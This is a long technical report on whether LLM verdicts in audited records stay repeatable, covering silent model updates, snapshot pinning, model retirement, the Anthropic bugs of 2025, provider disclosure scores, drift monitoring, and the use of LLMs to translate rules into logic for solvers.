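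A reviewer can also be held responsible. She signs the record, and her employer can retrain her or take the work away. If she signs an LLM's verdict, she is still responsible, but that means little unless she has examined the evidence herself.

The strongest objection is that a model's errors can repeat in the same direction, so they do not cancel out over many records. If one of ten reviewers misreads a requirement, about a tenth of the files are affected and a comparison with colleagues may expose the mistake, but if a single model misreads it, every file may be wrong in the same way. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), human annotators classed 316 of 500 Bengali social media posts as neutral in tone, while ChatGPT classed 446 as neutral, Gemini 460 and Grok 470. Claude differed in the opposite direction, classing only 173 posts as neutral and 231 as negative, compared with 90 negative posts for the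 human annotators. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), 99.5% of one automated judge's errors on a set of essays were scores below those of trained raters.

Sibony argues that organisations should correct biased algorithms instead of rejecting them. A consistent error is easier to correct than a random one, but someone has to find it first. The organisation therefore needs people to judge a regular sample of records, and they should write down their verdicts before they see the model's. Otherwise they may drift towards its answer, as Sibony says colleagues do when the boss speaks first.

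Whether to compare an LLM with a formal system or with experts depends on the question. The hospital's documents either list lot 12 as recalled or they don't, so a formal system is the right comparison and any variation is an error. When informed readers disagree about what a phrase means, a formal system can't give an answer until someone chooses a reading, so experts are the fairer comparison. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes writing an unambiguous version of the text for each reading and classifying those versions instead. A manufacturer could do this for "in this study" by recording whether the phrase covers each study separately or all of them together, and who decided. The manufacturer could then reasonably expect the same verdict each time.

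## Observation of hosted models across updates and retirements

A manufacturer that has settled the meaning of "in this study" can expect the same verdict next year only if the same model is still available. Most organisations use a model hosted on a provider's servers, and the provider can change or withdraw it. Outsiders study these changes by sending the same requests to a service over weeks or months and comparing the answers.

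Such studies are observational because a customer of a hosted service controls only the request. Suzuki, by contrast, controlled the server and could tie changed labels to batching by switching one setting. With enough repeats, a customer can show that the answers changed and roughly when, but rarely why. New weights, a stricter safety filter, an extra instruction from the provider, lower numerical precision and a fault can all look the same from outside.

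### Four events that can change an answer

Providers offer models under two kinds of name. An alias, such as gpt-4o, is a name that the provider can switch to a newer version at any time. A snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, should stay fixed, and engineers call choosing a snapshot "pinning". *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software that uses LLMs, includes reliance on an alias.

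*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives examples of model names and the models behind them changing independently. The name deepseek-chat stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. The table distinguishes this kind of change from three others.

| Event | What the customer sees | Example | Does pinning help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new version appears under its own name | A new name to choose | Claude Sonnet 4.6 after Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, while the old version lasts |
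| An alias moves to another version | The same name, but a different model | deepseek-chat | Yes, if the provider offers snapshots |
| The provider changes how it serves a model | The same name, with or without different answers | Anthropic's faults of 2025, described below | No |
| The provider retires a model | An error message, or answers from a replacement | Claude 3 Haiku in April 2026 | No |

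A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Since the 4.6 generation, Anthropic's snapshot names have had no date, so they look like aliases, although the company documents them as fixed. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine providers they examined use versioned names, but only five document a name that pins a snapshot. Only two publish a central list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to.

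### Two named versions compared

The best-known study of updates is now mainly of historical interest. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked whether numbers were prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 classified almost all of them as composite, so its accuracy was close to the 50% that a program always giving the same answer would score. The prompt asked for step-by-step working, which the March version of GPT-4 supplied and the June version omitted, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4.

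A programming test from the same study shows how an update can break a working system even when the model improves. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version put formatting marks around the code. After the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March ones.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) says that the fall to 10% happened "without any version change". This is a mistake, since OpenAI offered the two versions as separate snapshots. The fall shows how much two versions can differ, but it is not evidence that a provider altered a pinned model.

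Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice, a precaution that many later studies omit. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions changed. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%. Variation between runs could explain at most about a quarter of the change from March to June.

*ChatLog* (2023), an earlier project, tracked ChatGPT's scores month by month and inferred from sudden changes that OpenAI had probably updated the model. On a reading test, for example, the score fell from 58.1% in March to 48.2% in April. A drop like that suggests an update, but without repeated runs in the same month, nobody can tell how large a change chance alone would produce.

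An update can also change how repeatable a model is. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 as judges to rank other models. The two versions disagreed about which model ranked higher in about 5 of 45 pairs. When rerun on one benchmark, Sonnet 4.5 changed 5.2% of its individual verdicts and Sonnet 4.6 changed 3.6%. On a second benchmark, the newer version was less stable by a related measure (14.7% against 12.2%). An organisation that measured its error margins on the old version will have to measure them again on the new one.

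### Correct answers that an update breaks

Providers usually announce a new version with a higher average score, which says little about individual records. Researchers call an item that the old model answered correctly and the new one answers wrongly a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of formerly correct answers that break:

negative flip rate = P(new answer wrong | old answer right)

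Suppose a company has 10,000 records and a model that labels 90% of them correctly. An update raises accuracy to 93%, with a negative flip rate of 4%.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,640 | 360 | 9,000 |
| Old model wrong | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,300 | 700 | 10,000 |

The company gains 660 correct answers and loses 360. The net gain of 300 would be enough for a statistical survey, but an auditor who reruns the whole file will find at least 1,020 verdicts that no longer match the record. The new verdict is right in about 65% of those cases, so the company can't accept it everywhere, and the auditor can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the old verdict was one of the 360 that were correct.

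*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of successive open-model versions on six benchmarks. The rate of negative flips, where the newer version gets an item wrong that the older one got right, ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Formerly correct answers that broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
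| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | General knowledge, multiple choice | +2.1 points | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | General knowledge, multiple choice | −0.6 points | 29.1% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | General knowledge, multiple choice | +14.2 points | 24.7% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3 | Harder mathematics | +1.8 points | 55.2% |

One flip was on a problem about a teacher who has 5 classes on each weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students in each class who pay $15 each. The old Qwen model correctly gave a weekly income of $7,425. The new one gave $2,925, which is the result for 13 classes instead of 33, as if there were only 5 classes from Monday to Friday in total.

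These rates are probably much too high for the models that companies now use. All the models tested had between seven and nine billion weights. They wrote out their working on the mathematics problems, but none used the separate reasoning phase that many newer models go through before answering. The old versions answered only 28% to 42% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, so some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which almost any change to a model would disturb. Sheng and Lu also ran each version only once, with greedy decoding, so some of the flips might have appeared in a rerun of the old version on a busier server.

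The medical exam in the study by Chen and colleagues provides a rough check on a stronger model. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of all its answers must therefore have gone from right to wrong, or about 5% to 9.5% of the answers that had been right. The 4% in the worked example is therefore not unreasonably high, although this update made the model slightly worse on the exam.

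Sheng and Lu tested whether a new model's own confidence could predict which answers an update would break. On general-knowledge questions, it separated broken answers from surviving ones fairly well, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 (0.5 is chance). But that test included only questions the old model had answered correctly, and a company seldom knows which ones those are. On all questions, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, but accuracy clearly improved in only one of the three cases they report, by 1.8 points. This method also works only until the provider retires the old version.

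### Reports of change under a pinned name

Several studies from 2026 report that a model changed while keeping the same name. The most dramatic of these reports, and the least convincing, is Liu Zewen's *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026). Liu had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses while a program gradually came to favour the prompt styles that won. Liu then scored how much practice on one kind of task changed the preferences the program formed on another, counting a score above 0.5 as strong. The score averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, under the same snapshot name, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Liu concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation.

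There are at least two other possible explanations. Liu's requests went through a reseller's gateway, and the reseller may have passed them to a different model, or the gateway may have returned replies that the program couldn't use. *EPC* (2026), a protocol paper on the same measurements, acknowledges that they were not repeated on OpenAI's own interface. The program picked prompt styles at random, so eight scores of exactly zero are hard to explain unless it had stopped learning from the verdicts. Liu saw the effect again on 27 June when using the same snapshot name through another gateway. A fault in the first gateway fits these facts better than a change to OpenAI's snapshot, though a temporary fault at OpenAI would fit them too.

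*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides stronger evidence from a study of moral dilemmas with more than 1.3 million requests. Anthropic promises in its documentation not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. Yet a measure of Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference for whichever option came first moved by 0.09 over seven weeks (most of Huang's measures run from −1 to +1). The least stable behavior was how much the model reasoned when it could choose the amount. A change in the software that governs reasoning could therefore shift the answers without breaking Anthropic's promise about weights. Huang does not claim to know the cause and treats the date of a request as part of what the study measured.

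Huang also sent identical prompts to three other models again days or weeks later. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two weeks, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so 85.6% of the time after three to fourteen days. Luna's result doesn't show that the model changed, because Huang used a temperature of 1 and Luna's answers also varied considerably between repeats within the study. Its average position on the dilemmas hardly moved.

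Chishti and colleagues found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of an unannounced change in infrastructure. But chance alone could explain the difference, because they ran each prompt only three to five times and report that other prompts, repeated unchanged, passed in one run and failed in another.

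Kaplan (2026) reports in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They used an alias, so OpenAI may have pointed it at a newer version between the tests. The reversal matters a great deal to anyone who relied on the first result, but using a fixed snapshot might have prevented it.

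### Three faults at Anthropic

The best evidence that a model's answers can get worse while its name stays the same comes from Anthropic, a provider. Users complained about the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on an incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes, and it published a technical report five days later. It attributed the decline to three separate bugs in its infrastructure.

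The first bug sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had separate servers for inputs of up to a million tokens, and a routine change on 29 August sent more short requests to them. According to passages that readers quoted from *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The software engineer Kellogg points out in *Anthropic full postmortem* (2025) that routing was "sticky", so a session that had reached the wrong server tended to go back there. One customer could therefore get worse answers all day while a colleague noticed nothing. On Google's cloud platform, the bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

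The second bug put odd characters or broken code into some outputs. The third affected the choice of the next token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, but this method sometimes missed them on Google's TPU processors. It failed only with certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

The decline in Claude's quality at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* adds that the company admitted it had taken too long to notice the problems. Anthropic has full access to its own servers, whereas a customer who sees only the answers is very unlikely to be able to tell a routing fault from a sampling fault, or either from chance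 variation.

Some users had suspected that Anthropic was saving money by lowering quality at busy times. The company denied this outright in a statement quoted in *17th September 2025* (Willison, 2025). Outsiders can't verify the denial, though the detail in the report makes it more credible. A company keeping audited records could pick out the verdicts from those weeks and recheck a sample if it had logged the time, model name and route of every request, but not if it had saved only the labels.

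### What providers disclose

Anthropic's report was unusual, and Willison notes that the company itself said it doesn't normally share so much about its infrastructure. To measure what providers routinely disclose, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine of them on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change notices, retirement and safety evaluations. The average score was 44%. Cohere and OpenAI scored highest, at 63% and 62%, and Meta lowest, at 22%. Abraham and Bucknall also checked the documentation of seven services that host other companies' models against four criteria, and six of the seven met three of the four.

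Eight of the nine providers publish a changelog. These changelogs cover new models and prices much more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models, which fewer than half of the providers document by version.

The most important gap is that none of the seven providers that publish numerical safety results gives outsiders a way to trace a response to the evaluation of the version that produced it. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for instance, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers request snapshots with names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report does not match the two sets of names. Anthropic came closest. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, it states that it evaluated the final released snapshot, although some of the dangerous-capability figures come from other internal versions. Even then, a customer has to trust that the name in a response is accurate.

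A company that cites a provider's published results in its validation file therefore can't prove that those results apply to the model it uses. Tests that the company runs on its own documents, using its usual means of access to the model, are better evidence anyway.

The gap is technically avoidable. The hosting service Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the deployed files that changes if anything in them changes. A customer who records the hash can later check whether the files are the same, although outputs could still differ because of batching or a new type of GPU. Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts that publishes the numerical precision at which it serves each model.

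One author did the scoring from public documents and ordinary access, and the other checked whether the evidence supported the scores. A low score means that outsiders can't see much, not that the provider behaves badly. The scorecard also can't count changes that left no public trace.

### Detecting a change from outside

Customers can watch for changes themselves. Abraham and Bucknall point to two methods, log-probability tracking by Chauvin and colleagues and model equality testing by Gao, Liang and Guestrin.

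Log-probability tracking uses the token probabilities that some interfaces return. The customer sends a fixed prompt at intervals, asks for a single token and records its probability. Rounding makes this probability vary even if nothing has changed, so the customer averages over many requests and looks for a shift in the average. In a hypothetical case, the probability of "Satisfied" averages 50%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Fifty requests before a suspected change and fifty after it would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift to 50.6%. With only the sampled labels, the customer would need more than 120,000 requests on each side to detect the same shift.

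The method is cheap because each request can be short and needs only one token of output. It can also flag a change that alters no verdicts, such as a move to a new type of GPU, so it works best as a trigger for a fuller test. It doesn't work if the provider withholds token probabilities.

Model equality testing needs only the text of a model's answers. The customer collects one set of answers from the service and another from a reference, which may be a trusted copy of an open model or answers saved earlier. A statistical test then checks whether both sets could have come from the same source. One such test measures the difference between the two sets, then shuffles all the answers into two new sets and measures again, many times over. If the original difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the sources probably differ.

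The test's sensitivity depends on the number of answers. If a model labels a requirement Satisfied in 90% of runs and the rate drops to 80% after an update, about 200 runs before the update and 200 after have an 80% chance of revealing the drop. Suzuki's calls to commercial services, most of them with long documents, cost at most about 13 cents each on average, so those 400 runs would cost roughly $50, which is affordable for a handful of critical requirements but not for every record. Running many prompts a few times each is usually better value, since most updates affect more than one kind of question.

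*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a service that automates this kind of monitoring. It queries models at regular intervals, condenses their outputs into a statistical fingerprint and compares each new fingerprint with a baseline. It also compares each host with the pooled results of all hosts that offer the same model, which can help identify the cause of a change. If the answers change at only one host, the cause is probably how that host serves the model, but if they change at every host on the same day, new weights are a more likely explanation.

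A daily test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time will raise about 18 false alarms a year, so the monitoring service accumulates evidence over successive tests before it reports a change.

Kaplan argues that a claim of drift means little without a null test, in which two samples from the same model go through the whole procedure and should show no difference. Researchers should also report how large a change they could have missed. In his hypothetical example, the rate of bad answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Detecting that rise reliably would take around 4,000 independent answers from each version, far more than most published comparisons use.

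Kaplan also found that a change in a model's behavior can be visible under one setting but not another. He trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, increasing the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as that share grew, but with reasoning on, they looked normal until it reached 90%. This was deliberate training of a nine-billion-weight model, not an ordinary update by a provider. Still, a company that uses a model with little reasoning should not rely on a monitor that tests it with a lot.

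There may also be a legal obstacle, because six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either directly or by prohibiting use of the service to build a competing product. Providers are unlikely to invoke these terms against a customer who tests its own application, but an independent researcher who publishes comparisons has more reason to worry. Whoever signs the contract should ask for written permission to run and keep repeat tests.

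### Retirement and ten-year records

Pinning a model snapshot only postpones a model change until the provider withdraws the snapshot. Cohere retired command-r-03-2024 from its own interface in September 2025, about eighteen months after the date in the model's name, but Amazon Bedrock kept it until August 2026. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its interface on 20 April 2026, and Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A customer who needs more time may therefore be able to use the same model through another host. That host may use different filters or precision, so the customer should compare the two services while both still work.

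Retirement can also happen without an error message. Groq, another host, states in its documentation that it automatically redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. A program that requests one of the older models keeps recording verdicts, but a different model now produces them. The software should compare the model name in each response with the one it requested, and stop if they differ.

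Providers promise notice before they retire a model, and Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard measures that notice in days. The duty to keep records lasts far longer, at least ten years for European device manufacturers. If a provider gives six months' notice, a verdict recorded on the day of the announcement can be rerun only during those six months. For at least the next nine and a half years, an auditor will have only the record and the documents behind it. Doubling the notice to a year would still leave at least nine years without the model. Only a company that runs its own copy of an open model can choose to retire it later.

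During the notice period, while both versions are available, the company can still run a sample of past records through each and have experts read the cases where the labels differ. With the figures from the worked example, a sample of 500 records would produce about 51 such cases, including about 18 where the old version was right and the new one is wrong. The company should also run the old version twice on the same sample before the provider switches it off, to separate the effect of the update from ordinary variation between runs.

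## Experiments that translate language into checkable logic

A company loses access to a hosted model when the provider retires it, but can keep a file of formal rules indefinitely. Any program that handles the same logic should draw the same conclusions from those rules ten years later. Several research groups have therefore used an LLM to translate text into formulas, a step called formalisation, and a solver (a program that reasons over formulas) to derive what follows. Lenat and Marcus proposed a similar combination of an LLM and Cyc.

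The solver's part is repeatable and anyone can check it, but the LLM's translation has neither guarantee. If the LLM mistranslates the text, the solver works on the wrong problem.

### A valid proof from the wrong rule

Suppose the hospital's procedure also says when a pump may leave quarantine: "A pump may go back into use once a technician has repaired every fault listed in the recall notice." The notice for lot 12 lists two faults, one in the battery and one in the alarm. A technician has replaced pump 7's battery but hasn't worked on its alarm.

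A correct translation of the rule is:

- For every x: if, for every f, listed(f) implies repaired(x, f), then mayUse(x).

An LLM might write this instead:

- For every x: if there is an f such that listed(f) and repaired(x, f), then mayUse(x).

It has turned "every fault" into "some fault". The solver then produces the derivation below.

| Step | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For every x: if there is an f such that listed(f) and repaired(x, f), then mayUse(x) | The LLM's translation of the procedure |
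| 2 | listed(battery) | The recall notice |
| 3 | repaired(pump7, battery) | The technician's work order |
| 4 | There is an f such that listed(f) and repaired(pump7, f) | Steps 2 and 3 |
| 5 | mayUse(pump7) | Steps 1 and 4 |

A proof checker would accept all five steps because each is valid. The derivation never mentions the broken alarm. Soundness guarantees only that step 5 follows from steps 1 to 3, so a reader will find the mistake only by comparing step 1 with the English procedure.

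Other translation errors are easier to notice. If the LLM writes repaired(pump7) in one formula and repaired(pump7, battery) in another, many solvers stop with an error message. If it writes "recalled" in the rule and "withdrawn" in the fact, the solver finds no proof and the system records "Cannot determine." If the hospital reviews such cases, a person can then find the mismatch.

### How often translations fail

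For *In the Mood for Inference*, Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds (2025) asked Zephyr 7B, a small open model, to write formulas for pairs of sentences and then decide whether the first entailed the second. They also gave the formulas to Prover9, a theorem prover, and recorded the label it could prove. The table shows the share of correct labels for some of their test items.

| Test items and right answer | Model, no formulas | Model, after writing formulas | Proved from the formulas |
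|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, entailment | 77.6% | 71.4% | 8.2% |
| Conditionals, entailment | 48.4% | 74.7% | 59.8% |
| Quantifiers, contradiction | 3.5% | 82.5% | 27.2% |
| Negation, contradiction | 15.6% | 60.0% | 98.9% |

Writing formulas usually improved the model's own answers, even though the formulas often couldn't support the right label. Noble and colleagues suspect that the two sentences' formulas often had no logical link, for example because the model used different predicates for the same idea. The prover did very well on items whose right answer was "neutral", but the researchers counted an item as neutral whenever the prover found no proof, so useless formulas would have produced the same score.

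Prover9 rejected only 310 of the 3,600 sets of formulas (about 9%), all because of malformed formulas. Most of the faulty translations were therefore well-formed and would not have produced an error message.

Zephyr is a weak model by current standards. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) tested much stronger ones, namely GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model. On three standard sets of logic problems, each model's scores differed on average by less than one percentage point between reasoning in prose and writing formulas for a solver. Earlier studies with GPT-4 had found gains of more than 11 points from using a solver on one of the same sets, so better models have removed most of the solver's advantage on short problems.

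The advantage returned on longer ones. Wang and colleagues generated problems that needed up to 17 steps of inference.

| Steps needed | Reasoning in prose | Formulas and a solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

According to the paper's summary, the solver method retained 76.7% of its accuracy, while prose retained 62.2%. These figures are the last row divided by the first (73.7 / 96.0 and 59.3 / 95.3). Reading 76.7% as the accuracy itself would slightly overestimate the solver method.

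A solver is as reliable over 15 steps as over a few, so its results should not get worse with length. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to translation, because a longer problem contains more rules and the LLM has to name things consistently in all of them. On the longest problems, the solver method was right 98% of the time when the correct answer was "undetermined", but only 58% of the time when it was "true" and 56% when it was "false". This pattern would be expected if a faulty rule usually breaks the chain, leaving the solver without a proof so that it answers "undetermined". If one faulty rule is enough to break a chain of 15, an error in 3% to 4% of rules would produce the two lower figures.

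Each problem had a neat translation into logic because a program generated it from a logical skeleton before an LLM turned it into English. This favours the solver, so the researchers call its advantage an upper bound. But they allowed only one attempt at each translation and counted a random guess whenever the solver rejected it, which puts the solver at a disadvantage. Some models could hardly use the method. On one of the standard sets, GPT-5-nano scored 98.8% in prose but 45.0% with the solver.

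Ordinary documents often contain irrelevant material. In *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025) added irrelevant sentences to logic questions, such as encyclopedia text about a road in India or the statement "True is not false". The average accuracy of seven older models stayed at 73% to 74% when they answered in prose, but fell by 4% to 11% when they wrote formulas. The models tried to formalise the irrelevant sentences too, and often produced formulas the solver couldn't parse. The long encyclopedia sentences reduced accuracy least, apparently because the models left them out.

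Hoppe and colleagues then inserted a single negation that contradicted common knowledge, so that a text might state that all men are immortal. Accuracy fell by 12% to 13% with either method. The contradiction shouldn't affect a solver, which uses only the formulas it is given, but the LLM's training can still override the text when it writes those formulas. The number of unreadable formulas didn't rise, so the extra errors must have been in what the formulas meant.

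Sending error messages back to the model reduced syntax errors but did not reliably improve accuracy. An organisation that measures only how many translations its solver accepts could therefore see that number rise without the verdicts becoming more accurate.

### Rules with exceptions

Procedures, contracts and statutes are full of exceptions, which ordinary first-order logic handles awkwardly because new facts can never remove a conclusion already derived. A person, however, might conclude that a pump from a recalled lot needs quarantine, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that the manufacturer has exempted the pump. Logicians call a rule defeasible if further facts can overturn its conclusion in this way.

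*LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name for tax law, contracts and clinical trials. The system uses a logic language with built-in support for exceptions. An LLM selects the relevant rules, builds a graph of their concepts, and turns the graph into a program of default rules and rules that override them. A reasoner called ErgoAI runs the program. The LLM then receives the graph, the program and any answers from ErgoAI, and chooses the label.

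Averaged over six models and four benchmarks, LOGicalThought beat the best competing prompt by 4.4 points. On questions about American tax law, DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose from 65.5% with the best competing prompt to 72.4% with LOGicalThought, but o3-mini did better with a few worked examples (72.4%) than with LOGicalThought (69.7%). The largest gain on any benchmark was 13.2 points for simple if-then statements and 5.5 points for statements with exceptions, the problem that motivated the choice of logic language. On contracts, accuracy for statements with exceptions fell by 0.8 points.

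An auditor would worry about two features of the design. The first is that the system discards any rule that doesn't compile. If that rule is an exception, ErgoAI will apply the general rule to the exempted pump. Nananukul and colleagues partly compensate for lost rules by giving the LLM material from the graph, which may include the exception, as well as ErgoAI's answers. But this creates the second problem, which is that the LLM gives the final verdict, so the verdict itself is unproven even when ErgoAI has found a proof.

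### Translating every request or translating the rules once

These experiments had the LLM translate each problem from scratch. An organisation could instead have the LLM translate the rules once and ask a person to approve the translation, or have the LLM judge individual facts inside a formal logic.

| Arrangement | What the LLM does | What repeats | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate every request | Writes formulas for the documents and the question each time | The solver's step | The next run produces a different translation |
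| Translate the rules once | Drafts rules that a person approves | Every conclusion from the stored rules and facts | An approved mistake affects every record |
| Supply truth values | Judges single statements, which the program stores | Conclusions, for as long as the program keeps the judgements | The judgements are false |

Translating every request into logic does little for repeatability, because the LLM still has to run each time. Wang and colleagues ran their standard tests three times at temperature 0. With the solver, scores varied less across runs for all four models on one set of problems, but more for three of the four on another.

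A solver can often prove whether two formulas are equivalent, whereas comparing two English explanations requires judgement. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses such comparisons to translate requirements about the order of events. Several LLMs each propose a formula, a program finds where the proposals differ in meaning, and the LLMs revise them until they agree. *SymDiag* (2026), a system that looks for errors in a model's written reasoning, has the LLM produce both a formula and a plain restatement of each step, and flags any step where the two conflict. Neither method will detect a misreading that affects every version.

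Another variant allows for failed translations. *Prove What You Can* (2026) formalises each step of an LLM's argument separately and uses Prover9 to check whether it follows from the statements the LLM cited for it. A step that can't be translated or proved is left out of the validated set, but doesn't count against the answer. Each verdict then gets a status (fully, partially or not validated), which turned out to predict how reliable the verdict was. In an audited file, a person could use that status to choose which records to read first.

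Translating the rules once works much better for a hospital with forty rules about pumps. The LLM drafts the formulas, an expert compares each with the written procedure, and the program then applies the approved version. The model can then be retired without changing any verdicts. But the program still needs facts, such as lot numbers. If a clerk enters them in a form, no LLM is involved, but if an LLM extracts them from letters, that step needs its own checks.

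Human approval also does not guarantee a correct translation. The worked examples in Noble and colleagues' own prompts contain two errors. In one, "Danny is taller than Allen" becomes a formula about Alan, a different person in the same puzzle who is as tall as Danny. In the other, Lawrence is missing from a list of people shorter than Russell. Both errors are easy to miss in a long line of symbols, and both change what a solver can prove.

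Testing the formulas on cases with known answers helps catch mistranslations. A single test case, a pump with a repaired battery and a broken alarm, would have exposed the mistranslated release rule. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a similar design for computer programs. Its system can generate tests along with the formal rules and prove that the two agree. The paper warns against treating the whole process as formally verified, since nobody has proved that every translation is faithful.

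Amazon sells a product of this type called Automated Reasoning checks. *VERAFI* (2025) describes the product's method, in which an LLM turns a written policy into structured rules, each with a formal expression and a version in ordinary language. The ordinary-language version should help reviewers who can't read logic, if it has the same meaning as the formal one.

A headline accuracy figure for a product like this can mean several things. Suppose the product checks 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 900 comply with the policy and 100 do not. It approves 693 of the compliant answers and 7 of the noncompliant ones.

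| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved answers that are good | 693 / 700 | 99% |
| Share of bad answers that it stops | 93 / 100 | 93% |
| Share of all answers that it sorts correctly | (693 + 93) / 1,000 | 79% |

All three figures describe the same performance. The first two matter most to a buyer who relies on approvals, and the third matters to one who has to pay people to review the other 300 answers. If the testers took the correct answers from the formal rules instead of the original policy text, none of the figures measures how accurately the policy was translated.

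### Choosing the safer translation

Acar and Goldweber (2026) argue in *Safe Autoformalization* that when an LLM proposes several translations with different meanings, whether a translation errs by being too strict or too loose matters more than how common it is. Both work at Amazon Web Services, which uses formal rules to check whether a customer's set-up is secure. A rule that is too strict rejects some secure set-ups, while one that is too loose lets insecure ones through.

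The method first uses a solver to order the candidates from strictest to loosest. For the release rule, the solver can prove that "every fault" is stricter than "some fault" as long as the notice lists at least one fault. The program then asks an LLM about a case that neighbouring candidates treat differently, such as whether a pump with only some of its faults repaired may go back into use. The LLM should answer no, and the search then stops at "every fault".

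Only a wrong "yes" can release a dangerous pump, because a wrong "no" makes the hospital's rule stricter than necessary and keeps a safe pump in quarantine. The LLM also answers a narrower question than whether an entire formula matches an entire sentence.

Experts judged the results for 20 security requirements. All 20 chosen formulas were safe to enforce, whereas a majority vote among the translations picked an unsafe formula in 5 cases. Asking the same LLM one overall question about each candidate, without ordering them first, led it to choose unsafe formulas in 5 cases and reject every candidate in 6 others. The improvement therefore came from the ordering and the narrower questions.

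Even after twenty successes, the failure rate could be as high as about 14%. Acar and Goldweber confirmed 3 unsafe choices in a further 152 cases. There may be more, because they inspected only the cases that an LLM had flagged as suspicious.

### Letting the LLM supply truth values

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026), people write the rules, or enter them in English for translation, and the program asks the LLM about individual statements, such as "Valium is addictive". It asks separately whether the LLM can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. The prompts, which already appear in the paper's 2025 version, require the last line of each reply to be a fixed phrase.

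| Can verify | Can refute | Value in the logic |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Contradictory (a "glut") |
| No | No | Unknown (a "gap") |

Models contradict themselves too often for classical logic, in which a contradiction implies every statement. Allen and colleagues therefore use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction affects only the conclusions that depend on it. If the LLM both verifies and refutes "Valium is addictive", the program can't use that contradiction to derive an unrelated claim such as "pump 7 is safe".

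The paper's title refers to soundness and completeness, and the proof of both is simple. In logic, an interpretation is a table that gives a value to every basic statement. Logicians had already shown that this logic's proof procedure derives exactly those conclusions that hold under every possible table. Any table an LLM fills in is one of these possible tables, and any possible table could have come from some LLM. The two collections of tables are therefore the same, so the theorem still holds when an LLM supplies the values.

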